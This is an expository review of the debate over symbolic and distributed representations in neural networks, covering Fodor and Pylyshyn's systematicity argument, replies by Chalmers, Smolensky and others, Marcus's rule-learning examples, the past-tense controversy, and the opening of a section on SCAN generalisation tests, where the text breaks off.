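# Symbolic and distributed representations in deep learning: the neurosymbolic debate, reasoning and interpretability

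## Symbols and distributed vectors: what the two terms mean

Symbolic and distributed representations are two ways of storing information in a machine or a mind. A symbolic system holds its knowledge in discrete tokens, such as words or digits, and works on them with explicit rules. A neural network holds its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between many simple units, and processes everything as long lists of numbers, called vectors. Since the 1950s, researchers in AI, psychology and philosophy have argued about whether intelligence depends on symbolic or distributed representations, and whether symbols can arise inside a network that nobody designed to have them. Large language models have sharpened the argument because they are neural networks that do well at language, mathematics and computer code. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure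 of Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers traditionally modelled all three with symbols, and that the vectors inside a network look nothing like symbols.

### Symbols, structures, variables and rules

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, define a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of an expression, which they also call a symbol structure. Each occurrence of a symbol is a token, and the tokens in an expression are physically related, for example by sitting side by side. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three symbols but describe different events, and 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols but have different values. The meaning of an expression therefore depends on how its symbols are arranged as well as on which symbols it contains.

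Besides expressions, Newell and Simon's system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out, as a computer does with a stored program. Newell and Simon also require that expressions persist until something changes them, that the system can modify any expression in arbitrary ways, and that it can hold an essentially unlimited number of them.

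"If P then Q" is a symbol structure that contains two *variables*, P and Q. Any sentence can replace a variable, as long as the same sentence replaces it everywhere it appears. A *rule* is an instruction for deriving some expressions from others by their form alone. One of the oldest rules derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. If P is "cats chase dogs" and Q is "dogs run", the rule yields "dogs run", and it works equally well with nonsense words in place of both sentences. Attaching a value to a variable is called *variable binding*, and it also occurs outside logic. In "cats chase dogs", the value "cats" attaches to the subject position and "dogs" to the object position. Each position is a *role*, and the item that occupies it is a *filler*.

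Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, points out that the word "symbol" combines a semantic sense, in which a symbol refers to something, with a syntactic sense, in which symbol-manipulating processes operate on it. A pattern inside a network might fit only the semantic sense, reliably standing for cats without any process ever handling it as a token in an expression.

### Neural networks and transformers

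A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number, its *activation*. The connections between units carry numbers too, the *weights*. A sending unit influences a receiving unit by its activation times the weight between them, so a positive weight excites the receiver and a negative one inhibits it. The receiver adds up these influences and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

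activation of unit j = f(w₁ⱼa₁ + w₂ⱼa₂ + … + wₙⱼaₙ)

A typical *f* gives zero unless the sum reaches a threshold. Input units take their values from outside the network, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie in between. The activations of a layer, listed in order, form its *activation vector*.

Training sets a network's weights, which start at random values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes backpropagation, the most widely used training method for early networks and still the one used today. Backpropagation feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that brings the two closer, then repeats this many thousands of times. No one specifies what the hidden units should represent. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*,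 observe that networks without hidden units have no internal representation and simply map similar inputs to similar outputs. The question of what a network has learned to represent is therefore mostly about its hidden layers.

According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), this basic idea has not changed, though the scale has. A modern language model can have billions or trillions of weights, and it learns by predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a single character) across trillions of tokens of text. A language model's input and output are therefore already discrete, and the dispute is about what happens between them.

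Nearly all such models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in terms that later interpretability work relies on. The model first turns each token into a vector, which starts a running total called the *residual stream*. Each token position has its own stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream carries information between layers but does no computation itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

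*Attention heads* move information from one position's stream to another's. A head computes a query vector at the position it is working on and a key vector at each position it can draw from. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. At "dogs", a head might fetch information from "chase". The head computes what to copy separately from where to copy it from. Griffiths and colleagues liken this to looking up an address in computer memory, an operation central to symbolic computing. The similarity makes the transformer less clearly the opposite of a symbol machine than the networks of the 1980s were.

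### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions. In a *local representation*, each item has its own unit. In a *distributed representation*, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Both conditions are needed. If each animal had its own group of ten units, it would be spread over many units, but the code would behave like a local one because no unit would be shared.

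Five units that are either on or off can represent five animals in a local code, where each unit stands for one animal. If each animal is instead a pattern across all five units, they can represent up to 2⁵ = 32 animals, or 31 if the all-off pattern means "no animal". With twenty units, the figures are 20 and just over a million. But a local code can show several animals at once by switching on several units, whereas combining two patterns on the same units produces a blend that may match neither animal, or may match a third.

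Distributed vectors also have a less obvious advantage for items that vary continuously. Suppose the units must record a feature with *k* measurable properties, such as the position of a dot (k = 2). If each unit has its own small zone, accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units, *n*. Hinton and colleagues instead use large overlapping zones, so that each feature falls in many of them. The pattern of active units changes whenever the feature crosses the edge of a zone, and counting these crossings gives an accuracy proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, where *r* is the radius of the zones. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each unit less precise but the code as a whole 32 times as accurate. The method fails when features are too close together, because each zone then contains several.

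The main advantage of a distributed code, more than its capacity, is that learning about one item changes the network's response to similar items without any extra mechanism. Hinton and colleagues give the example that someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. The toy calculation below shows how this happens. The three apes share the first two units of the distributed code. One output unit stands for "likes onions", and its five incoming weights start at zero. The network learns the fact about chimpanzees by raising the weight from every active unit equally until the output for chimpanzees reaches 1.

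| Animal | Local code | Output | Distributed code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 10000 | 1 | 11100 | 1 |
| Gorilla | 01000 | 0 | 11010 | 2/3 |
| Gibbon | 00100 | 0 | 11001 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 00010 | 0 | 00101 | 1/3 |
| Dog | 00001 | 0 | 00011 | 0 |

Each of the chimpanzee's three active units gained a weight of 1/3, and the gorilla shares two of them. If we then teach the network that gibbons do not like onions, and repeat both facts until it gets both right, the gorilla's output falls to 2/5. Most of the weight shifts to the third unit, which separates chimpanzees from the other apes. The fondness for onions is now linked more specifically to chimpanzees, as Hinton and colleagues say it should be.

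The cat's 1/3 comes from the same mechanism. The cat happens to share a unit with the chimpanzee, so some of the chimpanzee's liking for onions carries over to it, though no evidence supports this. Psychologists call this interference. Shared units help only where similar patterns stand for similar things, so training has to find patterns for which that holds.

A five-unit code therefore cannot always represent all 32 animals and also support good guesses about them. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Four on-off units can give each of 16 coloured shapes its own pattern, but then the overlaps between patterns mean little, and a later unit usually cannot pick out "red" from a weighted sum of the four. Using one unit for each colour and one for each shape takes more units, but all red shapes then share an active unit. Olah calls this second strategy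 composition and the first superposition. He argues that they compete for the same space, although a network can mix them when only a few features are present at a time. The five-unit code can do both only if the 32 animals differ along exactly five independent yes-or-no features.

Distributed codes also fail differently when units are removed. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network with 20 units in its middle layer to link 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one middle unit usually made several words slightly less reliable and did not wipe out any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

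The distinctions between local and distributed codes and between digital and analogue representations don't match the contrast between symbols and vectors exactly. A network with one unit each for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" has a local code, but this brings it no closer to a symbol structure, because the same three units switch on for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". To record who chases whom, it needs something more, such as a separate group of units for each role, or a tensor product representation, which multiplies each filler vector by a role vector. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, note that neural network models almost always use digital representations too.

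### Origins

Eliasmith and Bechtel recount that both traditions had a paper at the same symposium on 11 September 1956. Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theory Machine, a program that worked in the language of symbolic logic, while Rochester, Holland, Haibt and Duda presented a network model of groups of brain cells. Symbolic programs did better over the next two decades, and in their 1975 lecture Newell and Simon drew a general law from that record, the *physical symbol system hypothesis*. It holds that symbol processing of the kind they define is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By this they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim that might be false. Work on networks,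 meanwhile, stalled after Minsky and Papert showed that the early single-layer kind could not perform some computations, and revived when backpropagation made deeper networks trainable in the mid-1980s. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) set out the case for networks in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton begin its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by asking what makes people smarter than machines, when people are neither quicker nor more precise.

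### Three claims about symbols

"This system is symbolic" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

Calling a system symbolic can be a claim about its behaviour, meaning that it acts as if it followed rules. A network in the 1986 Parallel Distributed Processing volumes learned the past tenses of 460 English verbs, most of them regular, and then did fairly well on verbs outside its training set. During training it even produced forms like "broked", much as children do. It often behaved as if it had acquired the rule "add -ed", yet it contained only weights. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Pinker and Prince's finding that the network handled some new regular verbs badly, which they took as a sign that such networks cannot master general rules. Smolensky would expect this mixed record. On his account, a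 network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and the result can resemble hard rules even though the network contains no rules to interpret.

Calling a system symbolic can be a claim about its internal states, namely that they are organised into roles and fillers and that the system's processing depends on this organisation. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, so the claim needs evidence from inside the system. McCoy and colleagues make this claim about trained language models, where the structure is learned rather than built in.

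Calling a system symbolic can also be a claim about its design, that someone built tokens, rules or an interpreter into it. This is true of the Logic Theory Machine and of the symbolic parts of a neurosymbolic system, which joins a trained network to explicit symbol processing. Claims about design are the easiest to check, because the designers can say what they built.

These claims vary independently. A language model that passes arithmetic to a calculator will multiply as if it followed rules perfectly, but the symbols are in the calculator, and the network itself may contain none. The physical symbol system hypothesis concerns what a system turns out to be "upon analysis", regardless of who designed it. A trained network could in principle count as evidence for the hypothesis, but only if the network's states met the whole definition, including persistent expressions that the system can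 modify freely. Showing that a vector somehow links "cats" to "subject" would not be enough.

### Marr's levels

Several positions in the debate accept symbols at one level of description and reject them at another. The levels come from the vision scientist David Marr, who explains them with a cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982). The *computational* level describes what the device does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. These constraints define addition whatever numerals the machine uses. The *algorithmic* level describes how the register adds, using a representation and a procedure, such as Arabic numerals and carrying the one. The *implementation* level describes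 how the algorithm is physically carried out, and a child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as a register built from transistors.

In Marr's terms, each representation makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals or a power of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Vectors also differ in what information the next step of processing can easily read from them.

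Griffiths and colleagues put symbols at the computational level. They argue that logic and grammar describe the problems that minds and language models have to solve, while networks better explain how minds solve them. Their evidence is that networks now show the behaviour that people once took as a sign of symbols in the head. This evidence weakens the inference from behaviour to mechanism, but it cannot rule out a symbolic mechanism, and they accept that networks may produce the behaviour by implementing a symbolic system. They also grant that all the networks they discuss learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as language, code and mathematics.

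Implementational connectionists hold that the brain is a neural network that runs a symbol processor, so that symbols are the algorithm and the network is the hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique leaves networks roughly this role. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had earlier argued along similar lines, conceding that memory is probably distributed but treating that as a fact about physiology. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, reply that their models are rival algorithms. Two sorting procedures can produce the same list but take very different amounts of time, and psychologists care about that kind of difference.

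This is in slight tension with the 1986 chapter they wrote with Hinton, which warns against seeing distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes and prefers to call them a way of implementing such schemes. The two statements are consistent only if the implementation is inexact, and the 1985 reply explains what that would mean with two comparisons. A program in Pascal, a high-level language, corresponds exactly to the machine code compiled from it, so a programmer can ignore the lower level. Newtonian mechanics only approximates quantum theory. It works well over a wide range, but only quantum theory explains where it fails. If symbols relate to networks as Pascal does to its compiled code, a symbolic description leaves nothing out. If they relate as Newtonian mechanics does to quantum theory, a network should depart from the rules in particular places, which experimenters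 can look for.

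## The argument that thought needs symbol structure

If symbols relate to networks as Pascal relates to its compiled code, a psychologist can explain thinking without mentioning networks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument for this view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argue that human thought has features that only symbol structures can explain. If they are right, connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network, must either leave these features unexplained or only describe the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

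### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Both sides of the dispute believe that minds contain representations, but they disagree about how one representation can relate to another. In a symbol system, one representation can be part of another, while in the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn have in mind, one can only excite or inhibit another.

A symbol machine and a network can both infer "A" from "A and B". The symbol machine writes "A&B" on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The token "A" is physically part of "A&B", and the rule works for any P and Q, however long. The network can use a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". Although the label "A&B" has parts, the node does not, and swapping the labels would not change the network's behaviour.

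Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system *classical* if its representations have parts that help determine the meaning of the whole, and if its processes depend on how those parts are arranged. The expressions that the system transforms must be explicit, but its rules for transforming them need not be, since an engineer can wire those rules into the machine.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise is that thought is *productive*. A speaker of English can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and a finite brain could manage this by building expressions out of reusable parts. Extra time or a pencil and paper often helps people with hard sentences, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than by their knowledge of the language. Adding memory to a symbol machine doesn't change its program, but adding units to a network changes the network. Rumelhart and McClelland rejected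 this premise, pointing out that people can barely process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have no trouble with "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also nests one clause inside another. But because nobody can observe an unlimited capacity, they rest their case on a second premise that assumes less.

The second premise is that thought is *systematic*. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, so knowing a language must be different from knowing a phrase book. Fodor and Pylyshyn say the same of thoughts. They call a mind that could think only unrelated thoughts "punctate", and no such minds seem to exist. Inference is systematic too, because anyone who can infer P from "P and Q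 and R" can infer it from "P and Q". A network could easily have one ability without the other, because nothing in its architecture prevents it from simplifying some conjunctions and not others.

Symbol structures would explain all this. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then a grammar that produces one of the two sentences also produces the other. The parts must also keep their meanings from one sentence to the next, a property called *compositionality*. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. A relation that is merely similar in some respect isn't enough. "Furrier than" also carries over from one pair to the next, but nothing follows from turtles being slower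 than rabbits and rabbits being furrier than Ferraris.

A connectionist who accepts the premises seems to face a dilemma. If the network's representations have no parts, it is a mystery why every mind that can think the one thought can also think the other. If they do have parts, and the network's processes respond to those parts, then the network is a symbol system, and a description of its units and weights only describes how the brain runs that system.

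Distributed codes do not obviously help, because a pattern spread over a thousand units can still stand for one unanalysed item. Breaking the thought into features such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" does not help either, because the features "John as lover" and "John as loved" have no more in common with each other than either has with "has a handle". A connectionist could promise to build only networks that have both thoughts or neither, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this stipulates what needs explaining. They argue that some mechanism must ensure that nature produces only systematic minds, and that symbol structure is the only one they know of.

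### How systematic are people?

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the second premise mostly with examples that readers can check against their own experience. They have less evidence about animals, but they are "prepared to bet" that any animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that nobody knows exactly how systematic or compositional natural languages are. The idiom "kicked the bucket" is a standard exception to compositionality, because knowing what each word means does not reveal that the phrase means "died".

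Some human learning is clearly not systematic in this way. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) describes an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse. The experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. People adjusted their aim there, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance, so they had not learned a rule that covered the whole screen. The second premise is therefore safest for language and explicit reasoning, and the argument for symbol structure applies only where that premise holds.

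Another objection is that systematicity needs no psychological explanation, because we simply wouldn't say that someone thinks "John loves Mary" if they could not think "Mary loves John". Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, replies by defining a "pseudothought" as a state just like a thought except that it lacks these connections to other thoughts. We would still have to explain why people have so many thoughts and never merely pseudothoughts.

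Evolution alone might explain this in a creature with few thoughts, but not in people. Lormand imagines an insect with only four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Natural selection could have given it all four directly. People have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, so selection cannot have installed them one by one. It would have had to produce a general mechanism, which would still need to be explained.

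### Networks whose codes overlap

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, as written, would mean that no network can represent structure. They show this for networks with one node per thought (local codes), then extend the conclusion to distributed codes in a few sentences, and every network has one kind of code or the other. But everyone agrees that a network running a symbol system can represent structure, so the step from local to distributed codes must be faulty. One could avoid the problem by reading the argument as a claim that only systems with classical parts can be systematic, but Chalmers objects that this assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn set out to prove.

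Lormand defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion but finds the same fault in their argument. They picture each thought as having its own node or group of nodes, so the presence of one group does not guarantee the presence of another. In most distributed codes, however, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would be different patterns on the *same* units, so a network that has the units for one has the units for the other. The network must still be able to produce both patterns. Whether it can do so without giving them parts is an open question that the 1988 paper does not address.

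Smolensky first replied that distributed representations do have parts, but only approximately. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves active features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves burnt-smelling granules, and with a coffee tree it leaves brown beans hanging in mid-air. On this view, a family of similar patterns represents coffee, rather than a single symbol.

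Lormand is not convinced, because the pattern left over from the cup looks to him like an ordinary list of symbols, "hot liquid and burnt smell and …", which means the same in any context. Nothing in the network marks the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff. A system that knew they were the same would need a further symbol for coffee, and he sees no reason why that symbol should depend on context. The example also does little to explain systematicity, because it doesn't show how a network would represent who does what to whom. Smolensky's later tensor product representations address this, though Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a code are not really present in it.

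Chalmers tried to answer this argument with a working network. He used five words for each position in sentences like "John loves Michael", which gives 125 active sentences and 125 matching passives. One network learned to compress each sentence, with its grammatical structure, into a pattern over 13 units and to unpack the pattern back into the sentence. A second network learned to turn the 13-unit code of an active sentence into the code of its passive without unpacking it first. He trained the second network on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. The first network unpacked all 50 outputs into the correct passives, and the reverse transformation worked equally well.

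A classical system would take "John", "loves" and "Michael" out of the expression and put them back in new positions. Chalmers's second network never takes the words out, so it does not look like a classical algorithm running on unusual hardware. It also can't have been looking up memorised pairs, because the 50 test sentences were not in its training data.

The result is weaker than a perfect score suggests. The first network had learned to encode all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so only the transformation was new. The second network was trained on 75 sentences drawn at random from 125, so its training almost certainly included every word in every position. Chalmers says the experiment is not a model of learning, since people can form a passive without first seeing more than half of all possible sentences. The experiment does show that a network can respond to structure without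 taking it apart, at least when familiar parts are recombined in familiar positions.

### Must systematicity be guaranteed?

In response to such demonstrations, Fodor and McLaughlin (1990) accepted that someone could build a systematic network. But they argued that one could just as easily build an unsystematic one, and that if systematicity is a law of psychology, a theory should explain why it *has* to hold.

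Chalmers replies that a brain with slightly different wiring might not support systematic thought either, yet human thought is systematic. He argues that systematicity should be judged by whether a brain or network reliably becomes systematic when it starts in a normal state and develops in a normal environment. Connectionists would have to identify the property that makes a network systematic and then show that development produces it, and he concedes that they had done only the first.

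Symbol structure does not guarantee systematicity by itself either. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation assumes that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and that any noun phrase can be the subject or object of "loves". A symbol system could instead have one category for lovers and another for the loved, with "John" only in the first. It would produce "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", and it would still be classical. A classical theorist therefore also has to explain why minds develop grammars with broad categories. Symbol structure makes that easier to explain, because a single category can cover many cases, but this is a smaller advantage than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed in 1988. For trained networks, the question is whether ordinary training reliably produces role-and-filler organisation, as McCoy and colleagues claim it does in language models.

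### Is implementation a defeat?

If a network's states turned out to have classical parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn would treat the network as an implementation of a symbol system, no more relevant to psychology than the biochemistry beneath it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that networks implement symbol structures but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology.

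Chater and Oaksford begin with speed. Neurons are slow, so a mental process that takes less than a second can have only about 100 sequential steps. One correct way to add two numbers is to repeatedly add 1 to the first and subtract 1 from the second until the second reaches zero. For 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 this takes a million rounds, yet most people can do the sum in under a second, so the brain's hardware rules out this algorithm even though it is correct. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that the limit rules out very little, because nobody knows that the firing of a neuron is the right unit to count. Chater and Oaksford answer that even if the true limit were a hundred times higher, many classical programs would still exceed it, since they typically need millions of machine operations.

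Chater and Oaksford also argue that networks are better suited to everyday inference. If Fred walks past at nine each morning to buy his newspaper, it is reasonable to expect that he is about to buy one now. The expectation fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging him, or if he already has the paper under his arm. A rule would need a list of exceptions with no obvious end. In a distributed code, similarity can supply default expectations, as in Hinton and colleagues' onion example, and later learning can override them. The idea is promising, but Chater and Oaksford do not show that any network can make these inferences about Fred, and they describe the connectionist work on such problems as embryonic.

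Chalmers parodies the argument by imagining two behaviourists who tell the first cognitive psychologists that conditioning is a fact, so a theory of mind must either ignore it and be wrong, or explain it and merely implement behaviourism. The behaviourists wrongly assume that conditioning is all there is to explain. Similarly, a network theory could account for perception, memory, categorisation and motor control, which may owe little to symbol structure, even if its treatment of sentences turned out to be entirely classical.

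So if a neural network were a "mere implementation" of a symbol system, that would defeat the hope of doing without symbols altogether. The network would still matter, because speed, errors and learning all depend on it. This would also matter a lot to anyone studying a trained network, because there would be symbols inside it to find.

### Copying a binary number

Marcus's own argument is about rules that apply to any value of a variable, and it does not depend on whether thoughts have parts. His simplest example is f(x) = x, which returns its input. Suppose someone sees the following examples and has to complete the last row.

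| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Marcus reports that the people he asked answered 1111. A network with one unit per digit, trained by backpropagation only on even binary numbers, which end in 0, generally answers 1110. It fails on odd numbers.

The cause lies in how backpropagation changes a weight. For the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, the change is

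Δwᵢⱼ = η × aᵢ × δⱼ

where η is a small constant, aᵢ is the activation of the sending unit, and δⱼ measures how much the receiving unit contributed to the error. At an output unit, δⱼ depends on the gap between that unit's own output and its own target.

The last input unit is 0 in every training example, so aᵢ = 0 and the weights leading out of it never change. The last output unit's target is always 0, so it learns to output 0 whatever the input. The other output units learn to copy, but their errors do not enter the formula for updating the last unit's incoming weights. Marcus calls this *training independence*.

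The simplest case is a network with no hidden layer, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs and whose weights all start at zero. After training on the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110, it has a weight of 1 from each of the first three inputs to the matching output, and 0 everywhere else. Given 1111, it returns 1110. A hidden layer lets the outputs influence each other indirectly through the hidden units they share. But the last output still has to learn its own connections from those units, and its target in training was always 0.

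Marcus tested whether the network failed only because it had never used one of its input units. He added a switch that told the network either to copy a number or to invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, so that the last input and output took both values many times, and then to copy the even ones. The network still could not copy 1111. It did not apply what it had learned about copying the first three digits to the fourth.

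No training number ended in 1, so predicting a final 0 fits the data perfectly. As Marcus stresses, the network's answer is therefore not a mathematical error. People, however, assume that all the columns work in the same way.

He also doesn't claim that networks can't represent rules. If a single unit represents a number by its activation, so that 15 is an activation of 15, one connection with a weight of 1 can copy any number, and the network can learn to do this from very few examples. But the designer has supplied the variable by choosing that input code. Such a network also can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as which telephone number belongs to which name.

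His evidence from adults is informal, but he and his colleagues also tested seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li" (ABA). They then heard new syllables, and paid attention for longer when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe" (ABB). At least nine network models of this result appeared within a year. Marcus's table lists nine models, including one of his own. The five with an operation that applies to every value of a variable succeed in generalising and the other four fail, though he marks four of the successes as only "probable". The split is striking, but Marcus classified the models himself, and some of the modellers had offered their networks as alternatives to rules.

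Later work supported his simulations with a proof. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* sets out simple conditions under which a learning algorithm cannot learn from examples that two parts must be identical. It shows that standard deep networks trained by backpropagation can meet these conditions, depending on how the inputs are encoded. A fuller version, *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), explains that if neither Y nor Z appears in the training data, the algorithm may have no basis for telling apart two inputs that contain them.

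The dependence on encoding and design matters for current models. Marcus's network had separate weights for each digit, but a transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so a copying operation it learns at one position is available at the others. The transformer's designers built in the assumption that all positions work alike, the same assumption people make about the columns, but they did not write in a copying rule. A token that never occurs in training can still cause the old problem, because the network has not learned to produce it.

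### The English past tense

The English past tense seems to involve both rules and similarity. Regular verbs seem to follow a rule with a variable, since "-ed" is added to a copy of the stem, whatever the stem is. Irregular verbs come in families, such as "sing" and "ring", that seem to depend on similarity.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland agree that rules describe much of what speakers say, but argue that children need not have such rules in their heads. Their network, the one that produced "broked", encodes a word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. "Sing" becomes #si, sin, ing and ng#, where # marks the edge of the word. The network's 460 input units connect directly to its 460 output units, with no hidden layer.

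Pinker and Prince's rival account, which Marcus defends, has two parts. An associative memory stores irregular forms and extends them to similar verbs. If the memory supplies no form, a rule adds "-ed". Marcus allows that the memory may be a kind of neural network, so the account does not rely on symbols alone.

New verbs are a good way to compare the accounts. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, found that people readily accept "splung" as the past tense of the made-up verb "spling", which sounds like "sing", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". Similarity to known verbs matters for irregular patterns but doesn't seem to matter for regular ones, since people were as happy to add "-ed" to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip". Rumelhart and McClelland's network depended on similarity in both cases,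 and it could make bizarre errors on unfamiliar verbs, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". It had no general way to copy a verb's stem, which people keep even when they get the ending wrong.

Frequency does not explain the regular ending either. In German, the plural ending "-s" applies to fewer than 10% of nouns, yet Marcus reports that speakers use it as the default for unusual-sounding words and for names, as in two "Thomas Manns". A learner that favoured the most common pattern would choose a different ending. Meaning and word origin also affect which form speakers use. Three-year-olds who hear about "ringing" a finger, in the sense of putting a ring on it, say "ringed" and not "rang". This verb sounds exactly like the irregular one, so a network that receives only sounds cannot tell them apart.

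Half-regular verbs are hard to explain with the two-part account. "Keep", "sleep" and "weep" become "kept", "slept" and "wept". Their vowels change, as in irregular verbs, but they also gain the final "t" sound that the regular ending gives "stepped". If memory stores "kept" as an exception, the rule plays no part in producing its "t", and the resemblance to "stepped" needs a separate explanation. In a single network, the same weights can help produce the ending of both words while other weights change the vowel in "kept". The network can capture this overlap because it is sensitive to similarity, but that sensitivity also makes it unreliable on "ploamph".

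Defenders of networks blamed the early failures on the missing hidden layer. Marcus counts at least 21 models of inflection, and he thinks the ones that do best on unfamiliar verbs have a separate way to copy the stem. Westermann and Goebel's 1995 model, for example, has a short-term memory used only for copying the stem, alongside an associative route for irregulars. Only about 52% of the verbs in its training set were regular, but it gave the regular ending to three of four new verbs that sounded unlike any it had seen. Four verbs is a small test, but the result suggests that copying the stem is a separate problem from how many layers a network has.

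Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that Pinker and Prince made much the stronger argument. But the dispute only partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's own case, because it is mostly about whether the mind uses rules, and they had insisted that a classical system need not store rules. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) find it unclear who "won". They conclude that the ideas behind the 1986 network nevertheless spread through much of the study of language, and shifted researchers' attention from abstract descriptions of what speakers know to the statistics of the language they hear.

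## Tests of systematic generalisation

Machine-learning researchers have turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought is systematic into a test for neural networks. They train a network on some combinations of familiar parts, hold back others, and count how many of the held-back combinations it gets right. The score depends heavily on which combinations they hold back, so much of the debate has been about what a good score shows.

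### Hadley's grades of systematicity

In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley graded learners by how far they can generalise beyond the sentences in their training. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses his grades to compare modern tests.

A learner is *weakly systematic* if it can handle new sentences in which every word occupies a position it also occupied in training. A learner trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to handle "Mary loves John". *Quasi-systematicity* extends this ability to sentences that contain other sentences, as long as the same words appeared in the same positions in simple sentences during training. *Strong systematicity* is the ability to handle a word in a position it never occupied in training. People seem to have it, since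 someone who has only heard "hedgehog" as the subject of a sentence has no trouble understanding it as the object.

On this scale, the perfect score of Chalmers's active-to-passive network shows no more than weak systematicity.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known test. SCAN is an artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

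jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" repeats the action. Anyone who knows what each word does can work out every command.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a vector forward from each word to the next. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the network on each test. The table gives the best result for each test and the grade of systematicity that Vegner and colleagues think it requires.

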